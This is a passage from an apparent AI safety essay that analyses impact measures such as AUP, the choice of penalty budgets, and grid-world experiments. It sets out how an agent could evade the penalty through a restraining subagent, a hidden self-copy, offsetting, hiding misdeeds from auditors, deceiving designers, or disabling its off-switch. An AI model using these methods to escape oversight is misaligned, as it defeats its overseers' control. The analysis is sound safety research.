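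He also found a way around it. A very capable agent could build a machine that monitors its behaviour and, if the agent ever starts pursuing survival for its own sake, limits it to the survival prospects it had before. The agent can then gain much more power over people without increasing its measured ability to survive. Suppose it could collect 80 units of survival reward after doing nothing, and still only 80 after building the machine and seizing the country's steelworks. The penalty is zero, even if the reward it could collect on its own goal has risen from 10 to 900.

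Turner's solution is to use the agent's own goal as the auxiliary goal. The penalty then depends on the rise of 890, and the agent can't hide this rise without giving up what it sought the power for. Turner gave a 65% probability that, for superhuman agents, penalising gains on the agent's own goal is better than penalising gains on other goals.

This version ignores reward from the current step, so that the agent can make ordinary progress without a penalty. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this makes it safe only if maximizing reward in a single step is safe. A strong agent might be able to do a lot in one step, even though a weak one can't.

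Building the watching machine also takes a strong agent, because the machine has to recognise what the agent is trying to do and reliably overpower it. Weak agents are more likely to escape penalties by accident, like the learning agent that couldn't see two steps ahead and so disabled its off-switch with almost no penalty. Better foresight would correct that mistake, but it would also help the agent design the machine.

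### A subagent that restrains its maker

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong explains how an agent could avoid AUP's penalty by building a second agent. In his example, an agent on a grid earns a reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button. Its penalty depends on how much its ability to reach a red button changes. This ability falls with distance. If each turn of delay cuts a reward by a tenth, an agent eight squares from the red button has an ability of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The parts of another robot, the subagent, lie next to the agent.

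The agent exploits AUP's step-by-step comparison with doing nothing as follows:

1. It assembles the subagent without legs. The red button is eight squares away whether the agent works or idles, so its ability stays at 0.43 and the penalty is zero.
2. It programs the subagent to wait and see what its maker does. If the maker heads for the red button, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough to keep its ability at 0.43. Otherwise, the subagent does whatever its maker would like done.
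3. It fits the legs and switches the subagent on. AUP calculates the agent's ability by assuming it would head straight for the red button. In that case the subagent would keep the ability at 0.43, so the penalty is still zero.
4. It does nothing from then on. The penalty compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so it stays at zero while the subagent acts freely.

A tight budget doesn't prevent this, because the plan uses none of it. F is zero even if the subagent goes on to cause a catastrophe.

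Designers could look further ahead, by comparing what would happen if the agent followed some fixed policy for several more turns. But the agent could program the subagent to behave well whenever its maker follows that policy, and to act freely otherwise. This trick fails only if the fixed policy is to do nothing, because the maker really does nothing and the subagent can't tell the hypothetical case from the real one.

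Comparing the world with one where the agent never acted gives more protection, but not enough. Suppose the shortest route to the blue button passes right beside the red one. If the agent takes that route, its ability rises from 0.43 to 0.9, for a penalty of 0.47. If it stays put and sends a subagent that it can't command, its own ability stays at 0.43. The rule still keeps the subagent from pressing the red button, but not from gaining the power to press it, which is what the rule was meant to prevent. Armstrong thinks this undermines AUP much more than relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues' measure, because AUP is supposed to limit the agent's power.

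Penalising subagents directly would require defining them, and Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling down the corridor might do the same job as a subagent. The agent may not need a separate object at all. If it could make itself unable to turn while walking, it could go past the red button without gaining the ability to step on it. A commenter on Armstrong's post added that the penalty doesn't distinguish between subagents and people. If designers removed the comparison with doing nothing, the agent would have a reason to stop people nearby from getting too good at the auxiliary goals.

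Turner first thought that using the agent's own goal in the penalty would prevent such tricks, but a critic named Ofer pointed out one that still works, and Armstrong described it to Turner in detail. Suppose the agent needs ten turns to build the subagent, and building it is close to the best thing the agent can do for its goal. If the agent finishes on turn 10, the subagent spends turn 11 restraining the agent and starts work on turn 12. If the agent idles for a turn and finishes on turn 11, the subagent skips the restraint and also starts work on turn 12. Working and idling therefore leave the agent equally able to achieve its goal, so it is not penalised for working.

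Turner largely agreed that an agent can undermine AUP by restricting its own future actions, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive. He didn't expect the problem to be fatal, because he had fixed earlier problems that critics had called fatal. But he accepted that this one was still there after every other improvement, which was some evidence that it was harder.

Even a simple agent could use a subagent to reduce its penalty on Armstrong's grid, where the parts are within reach and programming takes no effort. In the real world, the subagent might have to hold many abilities steady at once and make up for the resources used to build it. Armstrong expects an intelligent agent to be able to satisfy many constraints together when a less intelligent one can't. The agent also only has to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. So the same budget could restrain a weak agent but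 not a strong one.

### Cancelling a penalty in advance

*Towards a New Impact Measure* proves that an agent can't reduce its total penalty by cleaning up afterwards, because the total is a sum of absolute values and a further action can't lower it. The proof doesn't cover preparations. An agent could build a device that, at the press of a button, rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back to be smashed. The agent would get its reward for the rescue without needing a second action to undo it. Or, if it expected people to react strongly to its plan, it could arrange beforehand for them to react mildly.

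Concealment has the same effect, since people don't react to what they don't notice. AUP also penalises actions that change how likely people are to switch the agent off. Turner therefore expects an agent to do small bad things only if it is practically sure nobody will find out. He sees this as an advantage, because agents should rarely be that sure. But a stronger agent could be sure more often. If it knows which records the auditors check, and when, it can do and hide things that a weaker agent would avoid because it might be caught.

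Designers can't simply forbid all offsetting, because some of it is useful. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna gave the example of an agent that opens the front door on its way to buy groceries. If the comparison starts afresh at every step, the open door becomes part of the default. Wind or burglars may then get in, and closing the door counts as a deviation. Comparing with a world where the agent never acted gives the right answer here, because the door would have stayed closed. But it brings back the incentive to return the vase to the conveyor belt. The two baselines also differ in how they handle subagents:

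| Case | Compare with doing nothing at this step | Compare with never having acted |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the rescued vase back on the belt | No incentive | An incentive, if the reward is only for the rescue |
| Closing the front door | Penalised | Reduces the penalty |
| Building a subagent | Can remove the penalty entirely | Can remove most limits on gaining power, but not those on losing it |

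Krakovna once favoured the first baseline and now thinks something closer to the second is better. She would deal with the vase by improving the reward function, so that the agent gets reward for every moment the vase is intact. Daniel Filan, who was interviewing her, doubted that this would work for larger tasks. If an agent cured cancer, patients would live longer and do things with their lives, which would have many other effects that people want. Designers could hardly list all of these effects in the reward function, and the agent might offset any they left out. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and called the choice of baseline an open problem.

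Any agent can leave a door open, but arranging people's reactions in advance takes more skill, because the agent has to predict both the reactions and the penalties they would lead to.

### A subagent that leaves no trace

A commenter on Turner's work proposed a more extreme case. An agent releases a copy of itself on the internet and instructs it to keep measured impact at zero while it expands. The copy takes resources that would otherwise go to waste, such as the light of distant stars. If it hinders another agent, it gives that agent an equal amount of help. If anyone tries to capture its resources, it gives them up or destroys the surplus.

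Turner replied that AUP would detect the copy because its existence would change an agent's ability to achieve an arbitrary goal. The copy would raise that ability if the agent could take it over, and otherwise lower it by competing with the agent. The commenter answered that a clever enough copy would cancel these changes too.

It isn't obvious why the original agent would create a copy that only hides, since that doesn't help it with its goal. The commenter suggested that the copy could help very slightly, enough to make creating it better than doing nothing. It is also unclear how much harm the copy would do if it left everyone able to get what they wanted. However, AUP measures the agent's own abilities as a proxy for everyone's, because human abilities are harder to specify, so a copy could keep the agent's measured abilities constant and still reduce people's.

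A weak agent couldn't do this, because the copy has to anticipate every way its activities might register. The commenter doesn't show that any agent could, either. The cancellation would have to work for a wide range of goals, and some resources may be impossible to replace. The case is best read as a warning against assuming that a strong agent's activities always leave a measurable trace.

### Intent verification

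In 2018, Turner proposed a general defence against these tricks, which he called intent verification. An agent should take only actions that help it achieve its goal, since otherwise it might as well do nothing. Tricks for avoiding a penalty should include at least one action that doesn't help. Turner therefore suggested penalising any action that doesn't make the agent's goal strictly more attainable than doing nothing would. For example, an agent that makes paperclips could order wire without this penalty, but it would be penalised for hiding the order.

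Armstrong asked how the check would distinguish an agent that honestly tries to keep its impact low from one that unleashes a subagent. Both agents maximise their goal while reducing their penalty. Turner's answer relied on dividing plans into very small actions. Building a capable subagent may help with the goal, but programming it to restrain its maker doesn't, so the check can catch the programming if it has to be a separate action.

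But many actions aren't so small. Turner gave the example of "go to the store and buy food", which could hide something else. An action that writes an entire program could hide the restraining instructions in the same way. For these cases, he suggested that the agent follow the plan that would be best for its goal if there were no penalty, and stop when the plan's impact becomes too high. He left open whether small enough actions exist, and how the check should work if they don't.

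The commenter who described the traceless copy wasn't convinced that smaller actions would be enough. An agent that has run out of better options could release a copy that helps very slightly, and this would pass if the only test were whether the goal became more attainable. Turner thought some version of the test could deal with this, because the copy would probably help less than the most helpful action available.

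The check can also forbid actions designers want. Closing the front door doesn't help an agent buy groceries, so the agent would leave it open. Turner acknowledged that his first version might be too strict and said he preferred that to being too lenient. His 2020 formula, which bases the penalty on the agent's own goal, omits the check.

### Impact and human values

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that any further repair would be enough. He argued that any impact measure must depend on human values, fail to stop some catastrophe, or prevent the AI from doing anything useful.

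Shah used the example of AlphaGo, the AI system that plays the board game Go. If people had cared enormously about humans being the best at games, building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. It changed very little else in the world, so an impact measure that ignored human values would have allowed it. A measure strict enough to forbid it would also forbid a lot of harmless work. In the extreme case, designers could put a penalty of 2 on everything except doing nothing. If utility ranged from 0 to 1, the agent would then be perfectly safe because it would never do anything. Shah suspected that AUP might have this problem.

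Turner wondered whether Shah's claim could be tested, since people could always redescribe a terrible event as high impact after the fact. He asked for an example of a terrible outcome with low objective impact, which he had yet to see but accepted could exist. He also said nobody had named a goal that AUP made impossible to pursue in a low-impact way. He later gave a fuller answer about Go, arguing that an agent could beat people while leaving them able to beat it, for example by switching it off. The defeat would be a catastrophe only for people who thought a single loss ruined everything forever, and human goals don't seem to be like that.

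Another commenter then suggested a goal that does seem to be like that: never cause extreme suffering, including in computer simulations. Turner doubted that people's basic goals take quite this form, but he conceded that AUP does nothing to prevent such suffering. The mathematical framework he was using doesn't include the agent's own thinking in the world it affects, so suffering inside a simulation it runs has no measured impact. He considered this a separate problem and a unique kind of catastrophe. Still, it is close to the example he had asked for, and the agent's strength matters because a weak agent couldn't run such simulations.

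Turner and Shah also mean different things by "catastrophe". For Turner, it is a loss of the ability to get what one wants, so a measure of abilities has a good chance of detecting it. Shah counts anything that people would consider terrible, whether or not it leaves them less able to act. So even if Turner's conjecture is true, a measure based on it could miss some of the outcomes that worry Shah.

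On AXRP, Krakovna said she largely agreed with Shah that a useful impact measure probably can't ignore human values. She mentioned Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People would mind the spill only if the water was special in some way, so the measure needs some information about what people want to treat the two cases differently.

Krakovna didn't think this was a serious defect. Designers could include human preferences in how the measure describes the world or in how it weights different options. She wasn't certain this would be easier than teaching an AI system human values in general, but thought a separate penalty might at least make the system's reward easier to interpret.

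Turner originally wanted to avoid this dependence because designers need an impact measure most when they have failed to teach the system what people value. If the measure relies on the same teaching, it may fail too. F would then depend partly on how well the designers had captured human preferences, and a strong agent would be better than a weak one at finding the cases they got wrong.

### Drift without a high-impact act

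Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the worst outcomes may not involve any single high-impact action. He expects increasingly powerful AI to make the world change faster and become more complicated. People will understand less of what is happening and rely on AI to get anything done, until they can no longer choose where they are going. They may want to stop and think, but feel unable to because they don't trust everyone else to wait. Christiano thinks things are more likely to go wrong over months or years than all at once.

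People in this situation would also want AI systems to do a great deal, including helping to negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage the effects of other AI systems. Christiano asked in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more objective impact than this intended work. If they don't, a budget large enough to allow the work would also allow the drift.

The conjecture doesn't address this. Turner says it concerns a single capable AI affecting the world, not the broader consequences of many people deploying such systems. In reply to Christiano, he argued that impact measures could still help by limiting how far each agent pushes the world in any direction and by making sudden gains in one agent's abilities less likely, which might slow events down. He also hoped that low-impact systems could answer technical questions and help researchers solve the rest of the alignment problem,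 though he admitted that using their answers wouldn't automatically be low impact.

Slower change would give people more time to notice a problem, but it wouldn't stop them from handing over decisions one at a time. Suppose a government lets AI systems draft its letters, then rank its grant applications, then set its budgets. Each step may be reversible when it happens, and the impact of the next step is measured against a world that already includes it. After ten years, everyone may have forgotten how to do the work. This could happen even if none of the systems is especially strong.

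Christiano described a situation in which low impact would be exactly what people need. They would be able to transform the world quickly with AI, but would all have decided not to, and would mainly worry about doing it by accident. He considered this quite unlikely and said it would be unprecedented.

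## What happens when the budget is raised in small steps

Even if an impact measure assigns a large value to every catastrophe, designers still have to choose a budget, and they may not know how large those values are. Naiff and Goel note that an agent does nothing if its penalty is too heavy, and may have a large unintended impact if the penalty is too light. They say that deriving a satisfactory limit is an open problem even when the penalty is correct. Turner proposes starting with a tiny budget, raising it a little at a time until the agent does something useful, and then stopping.

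### Turner's reasons and Demski's objection

The budget in *Towards a New Impact Measure* is a whole number N of paperclip-sized units, so designers can start at N = 1 and add one unit at a time. Turner argues that the agent's impact then won't surprise them. He thinks this avoids many of the problems that arise when a powerful optimiser works against a safety measure.

Turner also considers deception. An agent with a bad goal and a large budget might pretend to have a low impact. With a tiny budget, the same agent could in principle behave well now so that its designers trust it with more later. But this plan would lead to more impact than doing nothing, and AUP would penalize the agent for the difference. Turner therefore expects the agent to make the best use it can of its small budget.

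Raising N also lets designers learn from experience. Turner prefers this to using a measure with no adjustable number, because nobody would know beforehand how much impact such a measure would allow. But designers can find out which plans a new budget permits only by trying it, so he wants them to stop raising N as soon as the system is useful.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the scheme invites abuse by people who reason greedily. Turner agreed, and saw no reliable way to automatically find the lowest safe and workable budget without building human values into the method. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a similar temptation, in which a leading lab has built an impressive system that its safety experts don't trust. Their worries seem hypothetical next to the certain gains from deploying it, and another lab may deploy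 its own system if this one holds back. Designers who raise a budget in steps face this choice after every step that goes well.

### Four plans under the constraint form

Suppose the agent knows four plans. Each pair gives a plan's utility and its measured impact:

- doing nothing (0, 0)
- plan A (0.4, 1)
- plan B (0.6, 2)
- plan C (1.0, 10)

A and B are useful and harmless. C is a catastrophe that happens to score highest on the proxy.

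Under the constraint form, the agent does nothing while R is below 1. It switches to A at R = 1, to B at R = 2 and to C at R = 10. Designers who add 1 to the budget at each step would see B at every budget from 2 to 9. After seven increases with no change in behaviour, they might well expect the increase to 10 to be harmless too.

Raising the budget in smaller steps doesn't guarantee that the impact rises gradually. At R = 9.99, the agent carries out B, which has an impact of 2, and leaves 7.99 of its budget unused. At R = 10, it carries out C and uses the whole budget, so an increase of 0.01 in the budget raises the impact by 8. This is a jump, meaning a large change in the agent's plan caused by a small change in the budget. The unused budget grows with each step until a better-scoring plan fits, and the agent then uses all of it at once.

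More plans might fill the gap. If the agent had a plan at every whole number of impact between 2 and 10, each slightly better than the last, raising the budget by 1 would add only 1 unit of impact. But designers can't count on such plans existing. A partial takeover may be worth nothing to the agent, because people would notice and stop it.

### When the penalty form switches plans

Under the penalty form, the agent compares plans by u − I/R. Take a plan p and a more ambitious plan q, which has both more utility and more impact. The agent prefers q when

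u(q) − I(q)/R > u(p) − I(p)/R.

Moving the utilities to one side and the impacts to the other gives

R > (I(q) − I(p)) / (u(q) − u(p)).

So the agent switches from p to q once R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility. For the four plans, the ratios are:

| Current plan | Switch to A | Switch to B | Switch to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/0.4 = 2.5 | 2/0.6 = 3.3 | 10/1.0 = 10 |
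| A | – | 1/0.2 = 5 | 9/0.6 = 15 |
| B | – | – | 8/0.4 = 20 |

As R rises, the agent makes whichever switch has the lowest ratio. It moves from nothing to A at 2.5, from A to B at 5, and from B to C at 20. The impact still jumps from 2 to 10, but now at R = 20.

The last column shows how A and B delay the catastrophe. If the agent's only alternative were to do nothing, it would choose C once R passed 10. With A available, the threshold is 15, and with B it is 20, because C then adds only 0.4 of utility for 8 more units of impact. Turner illustrates this with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for an hour's work, and a newspaper round pays $45 for four hours. The newspaper round pays $25 more for three more hours, which is $8.33 an hour. Someone whose time is worth $10 an hour should therefore mow the lawn, even though the newspaper round pays $11.25 an hour overall.

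Turner prefers the penalty form partly because catastrophes tend to require larger budgets under it. But useful plans require larger budgets too. The agent first chooses B at a budget of 5 instead of 2, so the budget that leads to C is four times the one that leads to B, compared with five times under the constraint form. The penalty form does far better if a harmless plan already achieves most of the available utility, as Armstrong and Levinstein recommend. If B had a utility of 0.95, the agent would choose it from about R = 2.1 and wouldn't switch to C until R = 160.

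Under the penalty form, the agent can also skip plans that designers would like. Suppose it knows a harmless plan D (0.7, 5). Under the constraint form, it carries out D at budgets from 5 up to 10. Under the penalty form, switching from B to D requires R to exceed 3/0.1 = 30, but the agent has already switched to C at 20, so no budget makes it choose D. Turner proves that if the agent chooses a plan at some budget under the penalty form, it also chooses that plan at some budget under the constraint form, and notes that the reverse is false. Intermediate plans can therefore split a jump into smaller steps under the constraint form yet have no effect under the penalty form.

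Naiff and Goel suggest that an agent should perhaps only take actions on the efficient frontier, where no other action offers more value for the same impact. This wouldn't rule out C, because no other plan achieves a utility of 1.0 with an impact of 10 or less.

Turner also proves that under either form, the budgets at which the agent chooses a given plan form a single unbroken range, so once it has moved on from B, a larger budget never brings it back. At large enough budgets, it always chooses the plan with the highest utility, just as it would without an impact measure. If designers give in to the temptation Demski described and keep raising R, the agent will therefore eventually choose C.

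### Why the agent's score gives no warning

Designers can't foresee a jump by watching how well the agent scores on its penalised goal, u − I/R. Let μ be the penalty rate 1/R, so that each plan's score is u − μI. Plotted against μ, this score is a straight line that falls more steeply for plans with more impact. The agent's best achievable score at any penalty rate is the height of the topmost line at that rate.

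When the agent switches plans, two lines cross. They have the same height at the crossing, so the best score doesn't jump. But their slopes differ, because one plan has a much larger impact than the other:

| R | Score of B | Score of C | Agent's choice | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.495 | 0.474 | B | 2 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Either | 2 or 10 |
| 21 | 0.505 | 0.524 | C | 10 |

The best score rises from 0.495 to 0.524 while the impact goes from 2 to 10. The agent switches plans exactly when the two are equally good by its own standard, so nothing unusual happens to the score just before the world changes completely.

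Designers would learn more from seeing the scores of the plans the agent rejected. B's lead over C shrinks from 0.4 at R = 10 to 0.1 at R = 16 and about 0.02 at R = 19, so they would notice C catching up. This would work only if the agent reported those plans honestly and somebody recognised C as a catastrophe from its description.

### Limiting average impact

Designers could remove the jump by requiring only that the agent's average impact be at most R, which lets the agent choose between plans at random. With R = 3, its best strategy is to choose B with probability 7/8 and C with probability 1/8. The average impact is then 7/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 10 = 3, and the average utility is 0.65, compared with 0.6 for B alone.

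Between R = 2 and R = 10, the probability of C is (R − 2)/8, so it rises without a sudden jump as the designers raise the budget. It is 1.25% at R = 2.1, 12.5% at R = 3 and 50% at R = 6. The ordinary constraint form rules out C at every budget below 10, whereas the average limit allows some chance of it at any budget above 2. If an agent makes this choice once a day with R = 2.01, its chance of carrying out C is only 0.125% each day, but about 12% over 100 days.

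The agent doesn't need to randomise for this to happen. If the impact measure scores an uncertain plan by its expected impact, a single plan that ends like C one time in eight and like B otherwise also has an impact of 3. The catastrophe floor would then have to cover plans that only risk a catastrophe as well as plans that are sure to cause one.

A limit on average harm is reasonable when designers can pay for the damage and recover from it, as with scratched paintwork, but it offers little protection if a single loss could be fatal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that guarantees a limit on the long-run average loss. The method automatically makes a penalty heavier after harmful outcomes and lighter after safe ones.

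### The buffer theorem

Turner's main result about raising the budget concerns the buffer, which is the relative gap between the budget at which the agent first chooses a satisfactory plan and the lowest budget at which it could choose a catastrophic one. An α-buffer means that the second budget is at least 1 + α times the first. If only B is good enough for the designers, the two budgets under the penalty form are 5 and 20, a ratio of 4, which gives a 3-buffer.

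The buffer determines how large the designers' steps can be. With a 1-buffer, they can double R each time without skipping the satisfactory range, because twice a budget that is too small for a satisfactory plan is still too small for a catastrophic one. In the four-plan example, doubling from R = 1 gives 2, 4 and 8. The agent does nothing at 2, carries out A at 4 and carries out B at 8. If the designers started at 0.9 and multiplied by five each time, R would go to 4.5 and then 22.5, and the agent would go straight from A to C.

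To calculate the buffer exactly, designers would need a list of every plan. Turner's theorem uses bounds instead. F is still the catastrophe floor. Let I_s be the largest impact of any satisfactory plan, leaving out plans that another plan beats on utility without having more impact. Let g be the difference in utility between the best and worst satisfactory plans. As before, utility lies between 0 and 1. The argument compares two budgets:

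- Doing nothing beats every catastrophic plan while R is below F, as the earlier proof showed.
- If the agent's current plan has less utility than every satisfactory plan, switching to the best satisfactory plan adds at least g to its utility and at most I_s to its impact. The agent will therefore have left all such plans behind once R exceeds I_s/g.

Dividing the first budget by the second gives F × g / I_s. There is therefore at least an α-buffer whenever

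F / I_s ≥ (1 + α) / g.

In Turner's example, catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of reasonable plans, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in utility. Since 10 × 0.3 = 3, this guarantees a 2-buffer. If reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, the agent will have chosen one by the time R passes 3.3, and it can't choose a catastrophic plan before R reaches 10.

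A refinement is to compare catastrophic plans with the worst reasonable plan instead of with doing nothing. If the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, a catastrophic plan adds at most 0.6 utility and at least 9 units of impact. The agent then can't choose a catastrophic plan until R reaches 9/0.6 = 15, which is 4.5 times the budget that guarantees a reasonable plan.

The simple criterion can understate the buffer. In the four-plan example, counting both A and B as satisfactory gives F/I_s = 10/2 = 5 and g = 0.2. Their product is 1, so the criterion guarantees no buffer, yet the agent first chooses A at a budget of 2.5 and C at 20, a ratio of 8. The criterion is also hard to meet when all the satisfactory plans have similar utilities. With a gap of 0.05, even a 1-buffer requires catastrophes to have 40 times the impact of satisfactory plans.

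### What designers need to know beforehand

To apply the theorem, designers need four numbers: a lower bound on the impact of catastrophic plans, an upper bound on the impact of satisfactory ones, and the lowest and highest utilities among the satisfactory plans. Turner points out that designers with good estimates of these don't have to raise the budget in steps. In his example, they could set R to 4 and get a reasonable plan on the first try.

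Three of these numbers concern plans the designers want. The designers can list some such plans and calculate the utility and impact of each, though they might miss a more disruptive one that the agent would also consider. The bound on catastrophic plans is a bound on F, which is much harder to establish. Turner accepts that reasoning about this ratio will remain informal, but he thinks it is better to reason informally about the right quantity than to hope that "the penalty is probably severe enough".

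Designers also need a safe budget to start from. Turner imagines a team that has proved its agent has a 1-buffer and plans to start at R = 1, then raise R modestly until the results are good. This could go wrong because nobody has shown that R = 1 is safe. The buffer is a ratio, so it stays the same if the team measures impact in different units. Dividing every impact in the four-plan example by 200 leaves the ratio between the budgets for B and C at 4, but the agent now chooses B at 0.025 and C at 0.1, so at R = 1 it would carry out C on the first run.

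Starting with a budget of one paperclip's worth of impact, as Turner suggests, is a sensible precaution, but raising it one paperclip at a time could be very slow. If the agent needed a budget of a million paperclips to do anything useful, the designers would have to make about a million increases. Doubling the budget each time would take about 20 increases, but this is safe only if the designers have good reason to believe in a 1-buffer.

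The theorem assumes a fixed list of plans, so it doesn't cover an agent that discovers new ones between steps. The designers must also recognise a satisfactory plan and stop raising the budget. Turner writes in his 2022 dissertation that researchers can't deal with extinction risks by trial and error. Raising a budget until something good happens is a form of trial and error, and it is acceptable only because of the evidence for a buffer. Without that evidence, designers could learn where the limit was only after a step had caused a catastrophe.

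### All or nothing

Some combinations of goal and impact measure leave no useful range of budgets at all. Suppose every plan's impact is proportional to its utility, so that I = ku for some constant k. Under the penalty form, a plan's score is

u − ku/R = u(1 − k/R).

If R is below k, the bracket is negative, so any plan with positive utility scores worse than doing nothing. If R is above k, the bracket is positive, so the agent maximises utility. With k = 10, it does nothing at R = 9.9 and pursues its goal without restraint at R = 10.1. The buffer is zero, however small the steps are.

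The constraint form behaves quite differently here. If the agent has plans at every level of utility, it takes the one with u = R/k, so its impact rises steadily with its budget. The penalty form needs impact to rise faster than utility to produce the same gradual change. For example, if I = 10u², the agent stops where a little more utility would cost as much in penalty as it gains, which is at u = R/20:

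| R | Utility of the agent's plan if I = 10u² | Utility of the agent's plan if I = 10u |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |

If impact rises more slowly than utility, the agent again does either nothing or everything. This could happen if each gain in power reduces the impact of gaining more, so that an agent that has taken over one steelworks can take over the next with little extra disturbance.

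A fixed penalty for taking any action can have the same effect. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes environments where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. If moving around changes next month's weather, a measure that compares the world with one where the agent did nothing will penalise every action heavily. The agent does nothing unless the penalty is very weak, and a very weak penalty may not prevent real damage.

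The four-plan example shows how this removes the safe range. Suppose that acting at all adds 10 to a plan's impact, so that A, B and C have impacts of 11, 12 and 20. The agent now prefers A to doing nothing only when R exceeds 27.5, and prefers B or C to doing nothing only when R exceeds 20. It also prefers C to B only when R exceeds 20. It therefore does nothing when R is below 20 and carries out C when R is above 20, whereas before it chose B when R was between 5 and 20.

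Lindner and colleagues expect this to be worse for agents that can predict the detailed consequences of their actions. They want a measure that distinguishes a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather. They don't recommend making agents worse at prediction, since an agent needs to foresee side effects to avoid them.

Krakovna objected to the version of AUP that bases the penalty on the agent's own goal, because she thought it set the task and the penalty against each other. The agent would probably either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on the strength of the penalty. The case where I = ku is an extreme form of this problem, because whatever helps the agent with its goal also increases its penalty in proportion.

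Turner's formula isn't quite that extreme, because it ignores reward from the current step. Shah doubted that this leaves enough room for useful work. He argued that pursuing a goal over time largely means putting oneself in a better position to achieve it later, so an agent that never did this could only get reward that was within immediate reach.

Turner replied with the example of a factory manager. The owner asks for a lot of paperclips this month, but will fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah thought this made sense only because the owner had named the forbidden actions. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or reduce defects by buying steel elsewhere. He also asked what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to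 cure cancer. Turner called these good questions and still thought the idea had some merit, but he accepted that critics had made good arguments against his particular equations.

Krakovna proposed a test with three possible behaviours: putting a strawberry on a plate, doing so while taking over the world, and doing nothing. An agent passes if it chooses the first at some penalty strength, and fails if it only ever switches between the other two. Suppose the first behaviour, the modest plan, has a utility of 0.9, and the takeover has a utility of 1 and an impact of 10. If the modest plan has an impact of 1, the agent chooses it at budgets from about 1.1 to 90. If the modest plan has an impact of 9, in proportion to its utility, the agent switches directly from doing nothing to taking over the world at a budget of 10.

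### What happened when researchers varied the penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested a range of values for the penalty coefficient λ in small grid environments. Lowering λ is like raising the budget. They suggest that designers could keep lowering λ until the agent becomes effective, which would reduce the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough.

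The learning agent showed a sharp threshold at λ = 1. In most levels, it earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which also ended the level. It could then collect no more auxiliary reward, so the penalty before scaling equalled all the auxiliary reward it could have attained. Dividing the penalty by that same amount gave 1, which was then multiplied by λ, so the agent's net reward for finishing was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, it never finished a level, however harmless the route.

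Below this threshold, the agent's behaviour depended on the level. In one level, it could reach the goal either by walking around a crate or by pushing the crate into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck. There was a useful range of λ, including the default of 0.67, that was low enough for the agent to reach the goal but high enough for it to go around the crate. Side effects began only at small values of λ.

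The off-switch level had no such range, because the agent couldn't reach the goal without disabling the switch. The best outcome was for it to do nothing. The learning agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, where the penalty for finishing any level would have exceeded the reward, so the threshold had little to do with the switch. A planning agent that could look nine steps ahead passed the same test at λ = 0.67, because it could foresee the shutdown.

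With Turner's revised formula, the threshold in this level was 0.125 instead of 1, so the agent needed eight times the budget before it disabled the switch. The new formula penalises the agent for following the best route to the goal instead of wasting time, but not for finishing the level, so this threshold is closer to measuring what Turner wanted to discourage. Krakovna pointed out that a single level is far from enough to validate the formula. This level also can't resolve her main objection, because its only useful plan is a bad one, so it can't show whether the agent would choose a good plan if there were one.

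*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow or die depending on how many living neighbours each cell has. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells in certain places or removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which its reward ignored. For the single auxiliary goal, they trained a small neural network to compress views of the game into one number.

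They compared AUP with an agent trained by the same method without a penalty:

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells (easy) | Higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 11% higher | 39% |
| Remove red cells | Similar | About 75% |

A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself. But when yellow cells kept appearing at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

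Turner and colleagues then varied the final value of λ on the easy task, using 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. At 0.1, AUP earned 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward, with just over half its side effects. At 0.5 it became more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving. Lowering λ corresponds to raising the budget, so designers who raised a budget would see first an idle agent, then a cautious one, then one that was useful and still fairly careful. That is encouraging for Turner's proposal. But four settings are too few to show whether the changes between them were gradual or sudden, and SafeLife contains nothing like plan C, which would reward the agent for waiting until its budget was large enough for a disaster.

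The SafeLife version of AUP doesn't divide the penalty by the agent's attainable reward, so a λ of 0.5 there isn't comparable with a λ of 0.5 in the small grids. Designers with a new agent in a new environment therefore couldn't just copy a λ that had worked before.

During training, the researchers steadily increased λ from 0.001 to its final value, which is the opposite of the direction Turner recommends. The agent therefore began with an enormous budget that then shrank. This does no harm in a game, where researchers can restart after any mistake. They note that AUP restrains only the agent's final behaviour, and that the agent can still make serious mistakes while it is learning.

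## What happens when the agent gets slightly stronger under a fixed budget

Designers who raise a budget in small steps assume that the agent itself stays the same. According to Naiff and Goel, they also assume that the agent changes smoothly from safe and ineffective to harmful and effective, with a range of budgets in between where it is both safe and effective. That range may be hard to find, and it may shift when the agent learns something new.

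### A fifth plan

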